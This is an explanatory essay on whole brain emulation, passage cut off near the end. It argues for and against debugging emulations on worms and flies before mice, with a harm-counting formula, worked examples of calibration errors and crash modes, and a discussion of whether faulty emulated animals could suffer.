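# Debugging brain emulation on worms and flies before attempting mammals

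## Brain emulation and the proposed order of animals

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying an animal's nervous system into software. Researchers would measure a brain in detail, build a computer model with the same parts and connections, and run the model, usually inside a simulated body. A good enough copy would do what the animal does, through the same internal processes. Nobody has achieved this for any animal. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

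The first attempts at brain emulation will contain mistakes, and if an emulated animal can feel anything, those mistakes might hurt it as well as waste time. This is the argument for finding and fixing errors on worms and flies first, so that fewer turn up later in emulations of mice, monkeys or people. The people who planned the field had already arrived at roughly this order of animals for engineering reasons.

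### Recording, mapping and running

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three capabilities: recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and running a model in a body. Recording has to come first because mapping destroys the brain.

Researchers can record from living animals by inserting electrodes that pick up electrical signals from hundreds or thousands of cells, or by engineering neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active and filming the glow through a microscope. They can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the others respond, a technique called optogenetics. Two neurons that fire together might be driving each other or might both be driven by a third, and researchers need to interfere with one of them to find out which.

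Mapping starts once the animal is dead. Researchers fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then follows every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work. Researchers traced its neurons by hand on printed images, with coloured pens, because their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the task.

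In the third step, modellers represent each neuron as a set of equations that turn inputs into an output, and use the connectome to determine which outputs feed which inputs. The equations contain adjustable numbers, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a neuron needs to recover after firing. Most of these numbers can't be read from the connectome, because electron microscopy reveals little of the chemistry behind them, so modellers tune them until the model's activity resembles recordings from living animals. They then start the model from some state and let it execute until they stop it, which is called a run. They can compare the run with recordings they held back from the tuning, or connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its movements with the animal's. If there is a mismatch, something is missing or wrong, and they debug the model by collecting more data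 in the laboratory and doing another run.

Modellers of small animals have enough computing power but lack the data to set their models' parameters correctly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers, Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as a worm has. The best worm recordings, however, cover about half the neurons, for minutes at a time. Schons also lists what he thinks any viable emulation must include: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, realistic neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. He knows of no model that includes all of these.

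### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by imitating its low-level operations. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward behavior, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of that behavior at some chosen level of detail.

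Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A language model trained on one person's diary will learn the writer's style and opinions well enough to produce convincing new entries. But the diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain, so if the model is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

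Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. A brain in state $x(t)$ at time $t$ receives input $I$ and moves to state $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$. Its output is $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model has its own state $X$, update rule $F$ and output rule $G$. The model simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, $F = f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes a model whose outputs are right only because of a cleverly designed $G$.

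An emulation can't be expected to match the original brain exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with a tiny difference in the starting state growing until two copies diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. By this standard, an emulated mouse that turns left where the original turned right may be working perfectly. A run is faulty when the model departs from the animal in a way its makers did not intend, for instance by doing something that ordinary noise would never have produced in the original.

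Nobody knows how detailed an emulation must be. Most participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap guessed that the necessary level of detail lies between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell. Brain emulation depends on there being a cut-off beyond which finer detail stops mattering for behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that it is infeasible if no such cut-off exists.

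Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) set a minimum for what counts as a brain emulation on *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report. A model must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome and a variety of cell types, and its time step must be short enough to follow individual spikes. In the report itself, they add that meeting this minimum has no bearing on how accurate the emulation is.

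### Four nervous systems

The animals in the proposed sequence differ enormously in size. The neuron counts and volumes below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the row above | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | – | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | about 470 | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | about 500 | 420–460 mm³ |
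| Human, adult | about 86 billion | about 1,200 | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

The jump from fly to mouse looks about as large as the jump from worm to fly when measured in neurons. The gap between fly and mouse looks larger when measured in synapses. A whole fly brain has about 50 million synapses, while a single cubic millimetre of mouse brain has about 500 million, and the whole mouse brain is more than 400 cubic millimetres.

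### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the work to fall into two phases. In the first, researchers would develop the basic methods and settle what level of detail an emulation needs. They would compile a complete inventory for some small nervous system, with the electrical behaviour of its cells as well as the wiring. They would emulate pieces, such as a retina, and build an automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a running model with little human help. Once the pipeline worked, the second phase would take it through a series of animals:

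1. *C. elegans*, or another animal whose nervous system has a fixed set of cells.
2. A more complex invertebrate, such as a snail or an insect, that can learn. Researchers could train the animal before scanning it and check whether the copy still responds as trained.
3. A mouse or a rat, to prove that the approach can handle mammalian anatomy.
4. A larger mammal, to find out how well individuality, memory and skills survive the copying, and to investigate safety concerns.
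5. A human.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected this second phase to consist mostly of scaling up methods that had already worked on small systems, provided those methods could be scaled at all. The evidence since then is mixed. According to Schons, slicing, imaging and tracing dead tissue works much the same way across species. Recording methods transfer less easily, and each new animal often requires its own breakthroughs. Fly neurons, for example, are finer than mouse neurons and require sharper imaging.

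Sandberg and Bostrom thought the first emulated organism might be a more complex invertebrate than the worm, partly because worm neurons are so small that their electrical behaviour is hard to measure. They considered fruit flies and freshwater snails promising targets, with well-characterised brains and networks that computers in 2008 could already simulate. They were firmer about emulating invertebrates before mammals.

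### The two-part strategy of 2025

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues proposed a similar order of animals and gave a more specific reason for it. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had listed scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result as the three required capabilities. They left open how much of a neuron's function could be inferred from its anatomy. That question was still unsolved in 2025, and recording from the living brain had become a separate required capability.

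Mapping a mouse connectome mostly takes money and labour, because dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. Recording every neuron in a living mouse, however, runs into physical limits that Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to overcome in the foreseeable future. Emulating a mouse will therefore require inferring what its neurons do from how they look, and researchers must first learn the rules for that inference in an animal where they can measure both.

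Zanichelli and colleagues call the first part of their strategy "detail-first". Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish (young fish with about 100,000 neurons). They would then build emulations and find out by experiment which biological details a faithful copy needs. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers working on larger brains would then be less likely to leave out something essential or pay for data that make no difference. They also expect that a validated emulation of a small animal would help justify the very large sums that a mammalian project needs.

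The second part is technology for mammals: cheaper connectomes, methods for inferring function from structure, and computers that can move data between processors fast enough. Cost is an obvious obstacle. Reconstructing one neuron cost roughly $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 each, reconstructing a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion. Schons reports that the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that human proofreading alone would take up to 17 years and $7–21 billion for a mouse connectome. He now thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million by swelling tissue to make imaging easier, using protein labels to give each neuron its own colour, and tracing neurons with better AI.

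The two parts of the strategy run in parallel, and it does not require mouse researchers to wait until a fly emulation has passed some test. Schons expects flies or fish larvae to be emulated first, perhaps within years, and mice and humans to follow after an enormous investment. But if his estimate for the mouse is right, a complete mouse connectome could be available before anyone has a reliable fly emulation, and researchers would be strongly tempted to run an emulation from it.

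### Sandberg's rule

Neither plan addresses whether an emulation might suffer. The 2007 workshop deliberately avoided ethics and the philosophy of mind, on the view that those discussions would go better once people understood the brain more fully. The 2025 report is technical, and its preface excludes ethics and consciousness. Both support the claim that starting with small animals is good engineering, but it would be a stretch to cite either in favour of doing so for the animals' sake.

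Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, argued that emulated animals have an uncertain moral status and proposed a "principle of analogy" for deciding how to treat them. The principle, which BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes, is that researchers should assume an emulation may have any mental property the original animal has, and treat it accordingly. Anything that would be wrong to do to a laboratory mouse would therefore be wrong to do to an emulation of that mouse.

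The rule is a policy for acting under uncertainty, so someone who doubts that software feels anything can still adopt it. One serious reason for doubt comes from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, cited in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), who argues that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of neurons, such as the way they convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model that copies only the pattern of activity might have no experiences. Chomanski also notes that some philosophers oppose building conscious machines because engineering errors could cause suffering on a large scale. Researchers who cannot tell whether their creation is conscious would not know to stop the suffering.

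Scale is a special worry with software. Sandberg pointed out in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations can be "instantiated several times, stopped, deleted, restored from backups and so on". With enough hardware, a laboratory can start a thousand runs of one emulated mouse in an afternoon instead of breeding a thousand more mice. Any error in the model would then be present in every run. According to the publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), Sandberg also asked what happens if someone "kills" one version and leaves the others running.

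Under the rule that an emulation is owed the same consideration as the animal it copies, the moral stakes rise as engineers move through the proposed sequence of animals. Most people would say that a worm, and therefore an emulated worm, is owed very little. An emulated mouse is owed a good deal more, but how much more is unsettled even for living mice. The US Animal Welfare Act, as Chomanski notes, excludes rats and mice, which the roadmap names as the first mammals to emulate.

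## The argument for practising on worms and flies first

If an emulated mouse matters more than an emulated fly, engineers should make their mistakes on the fly. Spelled out, that argument has five premises:

1. Faulty runs can involve suffering.
2. Researchers can find many faults by emulating small organisms.
3. The fixes carry over to mammals.
4. A faulty worm or fly run causes less expected suffering than a faulty mouse run.
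5. Somebody would try to emulate mammals anyway.

If all five premises are true, practising on worms and flies first would prevent some faulty mouse runs, and each practice run would do less harm than a faulty mouse run. Practising might still do more harm than good, because preventing one faulty mouse run could take thousands of fly runs. The fourth premise compares only the harm per run, but the conclusion is about total harm, so the argument also needs estimates of how many runs there would be and how much harm each would do.

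No published work seems to make the whole argument. Its parts come from neuroscientists, philosophers and a start-up company, most of whom were arguing for something else.

### Who holds the premises

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has defended the first premise for conscious machines in general. Sloat, in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, quotes his prediction that the earliest conscious machines would have all kinds of deficits, would feel them, and would have nobody to represent them on any ethics committee. Sloat also quotes Carl Shulman, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects most deliberate changes to an emulation, such as mimicking a drug or a genetic mutation, to leave it impaired or mentally ill. There is no obvious reason why accidental changes would be less harmful.

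Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, note that a brain emulation, like anything people build, will have flaws, some of which may count as mental disorders. They mention this only in passing, and only for human emulations. They mainly argue that even a perfect copy of a healthy human brain would inherit that brain's capacity for mental disorder, which debugging could not remove without making the copy less faithful.

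If no emulation feels anything, the first premise is false and the order of animals is purely an engineering matter. Or perhaps only some emulations are conscious. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg suggests that an emulation is probably not conscious if its electrical activity looks nothing like the animal's. He thinks an emulation having the equivalent of an epileptic seizure would probably not be conscious either, but this case worries him more. If he is right, badly broken emulations may be less likely to suffer than slightly broken ones. Fixing the crude faults could then produce mouse emulations that work just well enough to suffer from the faults that remain.

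The second premise needs more support than a list of what current models lack. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had connected a published model of the fly's central brain to a simulated body. The simulated fly walks to food, grooms itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that learning, hunger and hormonal changes are largely missing, that simulated vision has little effect on behaviour, and that the engineers chose by hand how strongly particular neurons should affect, for example, turning speed.

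But most of these are simplifications that the engineers made knowingly. Running the model may show which of them matter, which would be useful, but practice is most useful when it exposes faults that nobody suspected. If researchers find only faults in small organisms that they could have listed beforehand, the practice stage uses resources and prevents very few problems.

Zanichelli and colleagues are the clearest defenders of the third premise, since their plan for the mouse relies on rules learned in small animals. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to use full emulations of small systems to test early estimates of how much detail an emulation needs. Both plans were about accuracy and feasibility, and neither included an estimate of the carry-over, meaning the share of faulty mammalian runs that lessons from small animals would prevent. If the carry-over is zero, researchers could perfect a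 fly emulation and still first encounter every mouse fault in a mouse emulation.

Most people would probably grant the fourth premise. Ars Technica expects little concern about emulated worms or insects, since even the strictest laboratory standards put few limits on what researchers do to invertebrates. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, denies that virtual fly brains are conscious, but Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calls Eon's fly "a real uploaded animal". He says that nobody knows what it experiences, and that the company is working to give it a rich environment in case it experiences something.

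Both views are compatible with the premise, which is only that a faulty fly run does less harm than a faulty mouse run. If the two did equal harm, the practice stage would have to prevent more than one faulty mouse run for every faulty fly run to reduce total harm, and it is hard to believe that it would.

As for the fifth premise, Eon does intend to attempt mammals. Andregg calls the fly "just the beginning" and hopes eventually to upload people, and The Decoder reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That looks optimistic. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, cites estimates that mapping a mouse brain as completely as the fly's will take another 10 to 15 years. According to Sloat, the European Union put over a billion euros into the Human Brain Project, which was trying to emulate a mouse brain by 2023. Three years after that date, there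 was still no mouse emulation.

If the fifth premise is false, there is no harm to mammals for the practice stage to prevent. It might even cause some, because a working fly emulation would make it easier to raise money for a mouse emulation.

Sandberg, with his principle of analogy, comes closest to making the whole argument. Sloat reports his prediction that the first attempts will use animals with well-defined nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and that mice will follow. He bases this order on which brains are easiest to emulate and does not present it as a way to protect mice. In the Ars Technica article, "we'll need the practice" refers to practising good treatment of software mammals before anyone emulates a human. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint, connects Eon's fly to the possible suffering of future mouse emulations and proposes measuring that suffering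 using what neuroscientists already know about mice.

### Counting the harm

To compare practising first with going straight to mammals, subtract the harm that practice causes from the harm it prevents:

$$\text{net benefit} = c \times N_m \times h_m - N_s \times h_s$$

Here $c$ is the carry-over, $N_m$ is the expected number of faulty mammalian runs without practice, and $N_s$ is the number of worm and fly runs in the practice stage. The harm per run, $h$, is the expected suffering in one run, allowing for the chance that the emulated animal feels nothing. It is $h_m$ for a faulty mammalian run and $h_s$ for an average practice run.

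The carry-over is the share of mammalian faults that also occur in small organisms, multiplied by the share of those that researchers find and fix during the practice stage. A fault in a brain structure that flies lack lowers the first share, and a fault that occurs in flies but that researchers miss lowers the second.

Now take some invented numbers. Suppose 30% of mouse faults also occur in small organisms, and researchers find and fix half of those. The carry-over is then $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. Without practice there would be 1,000 faulty mouse runs, at 1 unit of suffering each. The practice stage consists of 100,000 runs at 0.001 units each. (A figure of 0.001 could mean that an emulated fly is a hundred times less likely than an emulated mouse to feel anything, and would feel a tenth as much if it did.)

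Practice prevents 150 of the faulty mouse runs, which saves 150 units, and it costs 100 units. The net benefit is 50. With more practice runs and the same carry-over, the benefit disappears:

| Practice runs | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 150,000 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 150 | 1,000 | −850 |

The break-even point is $c N_m h_m / h_s$, or 150,000 runs. It is very sensitive to the harm in a fly run, which is also the least certain number here. If a practice run causes 0.01 units of harm instead of 0.001, the break-even point falls to 15,000 runs. If Mineault is right that virtual flies feel nothing, there is no break-even point, because practice does no harm.

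A million runs isn't many for software, and laboratories may not control how many there are. Mineault reports that in 2026, after researchers released a wiring map of the male fly's nervous system, members of the public posted videos of fly-brain models playing Beat Saber and Doom, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find had no complete loop from sensation to movement. Such demonstrations are unlikely to reveal much about faults in mouse emulations, so if they cause any pain, they add to the harm of practising on flies and bring little benefit.

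The table keeps the harm prevented at 150 units however long the practice goes on. In reality the carry-over would start at zero and rise as researchers fixed faults, probably more and more slowly as they ran out of common ones, so they should stop well before the total harm from practice reaches the total harm it prevents. With the invented numbers, another 10,000 practice runs would cause 10 units of harm, so they are worth doing only if researchers expect them to prevent at least ten more faulty mouse runs.

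The calculation also makes other assumptions that favour practice. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of *faults* that researchers remove. This equals the proportion of faulty *runs* they avoid only in simple cases, such as when each faulty run has one fault and all faults are equally common. If every faulty mouse run instead had three independent faults, and practice had a 15% chance of removing each, practice would remove all three in only $0.15^3$, or about 0.3%, of the runs. It would then prevent about 3 faulty runs instead of 150. The other runs might hurt less with fewer faults, but the formula doesn't account for that.

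The formula also uses the same figure for harm per run with and without practice. If fixing the crude faults makes mouse emulations more capable of suffering, each of the remaining 850 faulty runs will do more harm. An increase of about 6% in harm per run would cancel the net benefit of 50 units.

Any other protection for emulated mice would reduce the harm that practice could prevent. In Ars Technica, Sandberg proposes virtual painkillers, which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. If these cut the harm in a faulty mouse run to a tenth, practising on flies would prevent only 15 units of harm while causing 100. It would no longer be worthwhile unless the flies had equally good painkillers, which would cut the harm it caused to 10 units. But pain is not the only kind of suffering, and an emulation without pain signals is a less faithful copy of the animal.

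### Three comparisons

All these figures compare practising first with going straight to mammals. They don't show whether practising first is better than working on all the animals at once, or than not emulating animals at all.

The field's planners have proposed something close to working on all the animals at once. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no single technology that had to be finished before the others could advance, and expected progress in many areas at once. Zanichelli and colleagues want mammalian technology to develop alongside the emulation of small animals. Researchers would still run emulated flies under such a plan, and if they did as many runs as they would when practising on flies first, the harm to flies would be the same. Some of the fixes from flies would also reach the mouse researchers in time, so the advantage of practising first is limited to the fixes that would otherwise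 have come too late.

Suppose half the savings in the example would have come in time even if the mouse researchers hadn't waited. Waiting would then save 75 units instead of 150. It would add no fly runs, so all 75 units would be net benefit, which is more than the 50 units from the comparison with going straight to mammals. If nearly all the fixes would have come in time anyway, waiting would save almost nothing. It would also delay any good that mouse emulations might do. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that clinicians hope to use brain emulations to test neurological and psychiatric treatments quickly.

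If harm to emulated animals is the only consideration, practising first is worse than not emulating brains at all. In the example, 850 faulty mouse runs still take place and practice adds 100 units of harm to flies, for a total of 950 units. The argument for practising first therefore can't show that brain emulation is acceptable. It can only help someone who already expects emulation to happen, or who thinks the benefits outweigh the harm.

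Emulating laboratory animals might benefit living ones. Sandberg told Ars Technica that emulations are partly meant to avoid the ethical problems of experimenting on real animals. Sloat counters that an emulated animal might matter just as much as a living one. She also points out that developing the technology will require living test animals, which the formula leaves out.

Chomanski surveys several philosophers, including Metzinger, who favours an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness, and John Basl, who proposes milder safeguards. Chomanski argues against outlawing humanlike emulations because he thinks a ban would give up their benefits and might leave the work to unscrupulous people on a black market. If a ban on mouse emulations would also leave the work to a black market, it would not eliminate the harm, and practising on worms and flies first might look better by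 comparison.

The fifth premise, that somebody will emulate a mouse whatever happens, allows the argument to ignore the option of no emulation and consider only how to prepare. But the premise has to be nearly certain if practice makes a mouse project more likely, as Zanichelli and colleagues' hopes for investment suggest it could. Suppose a successful fly emulation guaranteed that a mouse project would follow. Practising first would then lead to 950 units of harm. Without practice, the expected harm would be 1,000 units multiplied by the chance that somebody emulated a mouse anyway. Practising first would do less harm only if that chance were above 95%.

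## How emulations go wrong, and whether a faulty run can hurt

The harm from a faulty mouse run depends on what is wrong with the model, so counting every faulty run as one unit of suffering hides large differences. An emulated mouse whose neural activity stops a tenth of a second into a run probably suffers very little, while one that feels pain at every touch could suffer for as long as the run lasts.

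A fidelity error is something in the animal that the model lacks or copies wrongly, such as a lost connection or an omitted signalling chemical. In a calibration failure, the model has the right parts but the wrong numerical settings, such as synapses that are too strong. A crash mode is a way activity can break down, such as when it falls silent, locks into one pattern or grows uncontrollably as in a seizure. Both fidelity errors and calibration failures can cause crashes.

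When a model fails to match the animal, Zanichelli and colleagues blame missing structure, too little data on how the neurons behave, or poor modelling choices. Missing structure is a fidelity error. Too little data usually causes calibration failures, and poor modelling choices can cause either kind of error.

Tracing a symptom back to its cause may be hard. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that researchers can emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, provided they know its parts and the local rules by which they affect one another. That would make emulation much easier, but a team that doesn't know what a circuit is for may not recognise when the circuit is doing the wrong thing.

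### A missing chemical

A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to one another. They include serotonin, dopamine, histamine and many neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids that neurons use as signals). Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, draws on work by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder to report that every neuron and synapse in the worm is subject to neuromodulation. Mandelbaum adds that in nervous systems generally, neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, and can activate or silence a whole circuit.

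Suppose a hungry animal releases a chemical that makes certain neurons fire in bursts, and the bursts start a search for food. A model without the chemical can't produce the bursts, even if every neuron and synapse is in the right place. The emulated animal behaves as though it has just eaten, however long it goes without food. If the modellers recorded only from well-fed animals, their model could match every recording and still fail when they withhold simulated food.

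Tuning can hide the fault. If the recordings come from hungry animals instead, the modellers may strengthen the synapses until the neurons burst without the chemical. The emulated animal will then search for food straight after a meal. Weakening the synapses again won't fix this, although it looks like a calibration failure.

Researchers may not know which chemical to add to an emulation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the brain uses hundreds of neurotransmitters and neuromodulators, but researchers have sensors to detect only a small fraction of them in a living brain.

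### One badly set neuron

Calibration failures are easiest to see in a single neuron. Modellers often use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which is among the simplest models that produce spikes. (More detailed ones, called Hodgkin–Huxley models, track the channels through which charged particles cross the cell's membrane.) Its voltage $V$ changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

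The terms are as follows:

- $V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and $dV/dt$ is how fast it is changing.
- $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the voltage at which the cell settles without input, typically around −65 millivolts.
- $-(V - V_{\text{rest}})$ is the leak. It pulls the voltage back towards rest, and pulls harder the further away the voltage is.
- $I(t)$ is the current flowing into the cell at time $t$, mostly through synapses.
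- $R$ is the membrane's resistance, which determines how much a given current changes the voltage.
- $\tau$ is the time constant, which determines how quickly the voltage responds. A typical value is 20 milliseconds.

The equation describes the voltage between spikes. When the voltage reaches a threshold, say −50 millivolts, the neuron fires. The program then resets the voltage, here to its resting value, and holds it there for about two milliseconds while the neuron recovers. Each spike sends current to the neurons downstream.

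A connectome shows which neurons contribute to $I(t)$ and through how many synapses, but not the resistance, the threshold or how much current each synapse delivers.

Now give the neuron a steady input strong enough to raise its voltage by 16 millivolts. It needs 15 to reach the threshold, so it fires, about 17 times a second. If the modellers make its synapses 10% too weak, the same input raises the voltage by only 14.4 millivolts. The voltage levels off at −50.6 millivolts and the neuron never fires. If a muscle depends on that neuron, the muscle goes limp. Making the synapses 10% too strong has a milder effect, raising the firing rate to about 25 spikes a second. (In an animal, random fluctuations would sometimes push the weakened neuron over its threshold, so it would fire occasionally.)

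Recordings don't always expose such errors. In the equation, $R$ and $I$ appear only as a product, so a modeller who doubles the resistance and halves every synaptic current will get the same voltages. Researchers can tell the two versions apart by injecting a known current through an electrode, because the neuron with twice the resistance will respond twice as strongly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that passive recordings often fit more than one set of parameters, so researchers also need to interfere with neurons and measure the result.

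### From a small error to a crash

Neurons also excite one another in loops, which can magnify a small calibration failure. Consider a network in which output is proportional to input, and let the feedback gain $g$ be the fraction of activity that returns after one trip around the loop. One unit of steady input produces one unit of activity directly, $g$ units after one trip, $g^2$ after two, and so on. If $g$ is less than 1, the total is

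$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

With $g = 0.95$ the network amplifies its input 20 times. Changing the strength of every synapse in the loop by a few per cent changes $g$ by the same percentage, but it changes the amplification much more:

| Strength of synapses | Gain $g$ | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 4% too weak | 0.912 | 11 |
| Correct | 0.95 | 20 |
| 1% too strong | 0.960 | 25 |
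| 4% too strong | 0.988 | 83 |
| 6% too strong | 1.007 | none (activity runs away) |

Synapses can be about 5.3% too strong before $g$ reaches 1. Above that limit, each trip around the loop returns more activity than went in. With synapses 6% too strong, activity grows by 0.7% per trip. If a trip takes 10 milliseconds, activity doubles about once a second. If a touch to the simulated body makes a few neurons respond, activity will be about a thousand times as high ten seconds later.

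A network can also be badly wrong without crashing. With the correct synapses, the response to a brief touch falls by half after about 14 trips around the loop. With synapses 4% too strong, that takes about 57 trips, so the response lasts roughly four times as long.

The same error matters more when the animal's own network is closer to the limit. If $g$ were 0.5, synapses 4% too strong would raise the amplification only from 2 to 2.08.

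This model omits many features of real networks, including the limit on how fast neurons can fire. A neuron that needs two milliseconds to recover can fire at most 500 times a second, so a runaway network ends up locked near its maximum rate or fires in synchronised bursts as its synapses run short of transmitter and recover. Living neurons also adjust their excitability over hours or days to keep activity within a normal range. A model with fixed synapses lacks this protection and may fail because of an error that the animal would have compensated for.

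Inhibition (neurons suppressing one another) can make a network more or less sensitive to modelling errors. Suppose excitation returns 5 units of activity for each unit that goes around the loop, and inhibition that acts equally fast removes 4.05. The net gain is 0.95, as before. If the modellers make only the excitatory synapses 1% too strong, excitation returns 5.05 units, the net gain rises to 1, and activity no longer dies down. If inhibition removes 6 units instead, the net gain is −1, and the same 1% error makes almost no difference. Researchers need to know which of these networks they are copying to work out how accurate their settings must be.

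### Runs too broken to feel anything

If the emulated neurons all stop firing, no brain activity is left to produce an experience, and hardly anyone would worry about the rest of that run. Runaway activity, which resembles a seizure, is harder to judge.

Human epilepsy suggests that whether runaway activity hurts depends on how far it spreads. A seizure that involves most of the brain usually causes a loss of awareness. A seizure confined to one region can leave the person awake, and some people feel intense fear during one. So it matters whether a runaway loop involves the whole emulated brain or only part of it, such as a circuit involved in fear. A run that locks into one pattern of activity might also hurt if that pattern is the one that accompanies pain.

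A faulty emulation takes time to crash. Activity grows a thousandfold in about ten seconds if synapses are 6% too strong, and in about half a second if they are 20% too strong. If the emulated animal can feel anything, it has more time to do so when the error is small. Ten seconds of distress is not much, but a laboratory might restart the model thousands of times while looking for the fault.

### Damaged runs that still feel

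Live Science reports that Sandberg worried early scans for human emulations might be flawed, "leading to brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take ...". He said it might be wrong to switch them off, and he was unsure whether researchers could store them while trying to make a better version. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports him saying in a talk that emulations might have lives not worth experiencing, or be unable to express their wishes.

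Brain damage is not always painful. An emulated mouse that has lost part of its sense of smell may live a duller life without being in pain. But a fault could make an emulation suffer in at least three ways.

A faulty emulation could amplify pain. Suppose a feedback loop with a gain of 0.95 belongs to a circuit that processes injury. If its synapses are 4% too strong, a steady pinch produces about four times as much activity as it should. Nobody knows whether pain would increase by the same factor, but it would be rash to assume it wouldn't increase at all.

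A fault could also remove pain relief. The brain's own opioids dampen pain, but they are neuropeptides, which a model built only from a connectome leaves out. Such a model also leaves out chemicals that contribute to fear and distress, so an emulation without neuromodulators might suffer either more or less than the animal.

The fault could also lie outside the brain. An emulated brain needs a body and surroundings to work properly, as Gizmodo notes. If engineers copied a mouse's brain perfectly but forgot to send it signals from the simulated stomach, the mouse might stay hungry however much it ate. A team that checked only the neurons would find nothing wrong.

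### Normal behaviour with something wrong inside

The hungry mouse's constant eating would at least reveal the fault. Other faults may leave behaviour unchanged. For example, a mouse model's pain circuit might be twice as active as it should be, while the connections from that circuit to the muscles are half as strong. The two errors would cancel, and the emulated mouse would flinch exactly as a real mouse does.

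Tuning can produce such pairs of errors. Adjusting a model until its movements look right constrains only the product of the two settings, just as recording voltage constrains only the product of resistance and current. The result would be a simulation of the mouse rather than an emulation.

Recordings from inside the brain would help, but much of the available data was recorded too slowly. Methods that film glowing neurons often take 1 to 30 images a second, so they can miss spikes in many types of neuron (according to Zanichelli and colleagues). A model could therefore match the film and still have the wrong pattern of spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues want future tests of emulations to cover embodied behaviour and responses to controlled interference as well as predictions of activity. In the mouse with two cancelling errors, stimulating the pain circuit's output directly would produce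 half the normal flinch and reveal the weak connections.

Even these tests measure only how well an emulation works. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, points out that the choice of success criteria depends on assumptions in the philosophy of mind. Matching spikes could satisfy someone who thinks that experience depends only on the pattern of spikes, but not someone who thinks it depends on the chemistry inside each cell.

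Sandberg told Live Science that settling whether software can suffer may require a human emulation, because people could ask it whether it was conscious and in pain. Nobody can question a mouse this way, and even a human emulation could answer wrongly if its circuits for speech or self-knowledge were faulty.

### Whether harm peaks midway

The gain example shows how repairs could make a mouse emulation more capable of suffering. Once engineers fix the runaway loop, a run that would have crashed within a second might last for weeks with a fault still in its pain circuit. The harm per run would start low, rise as the emulation began to work, and fall only as researchers removed the last serious faults. This is an objection to practising on worms and flies first, because lessons from small animals seem most likely to help fix the crude faults that keep a mouse emulation from feeling anything.

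The objection can be tested with a simple model. Let $q$ be the share of the mouse faults that researchers have fixed, and treat the harm in a run as the emulation's capacity to feel multiplied by the share of faults that remain, $1-q$. How the capacity to feel depends on $q$ is unknown, so consider three possibilities:

- If even the crudest emulation feels as much as a healthy one, the harm is $1-q$. It falls with every repair and there is no midway peak.
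- If the capacity to feel grows in step with the repairs, the harm is $q(1-q)$, which peaks when researchers have fixed half the faults.
- If an emulation needs to be nearly right before it feels much, the harm might be $q^4(1-q)$, which peaks at 80%.

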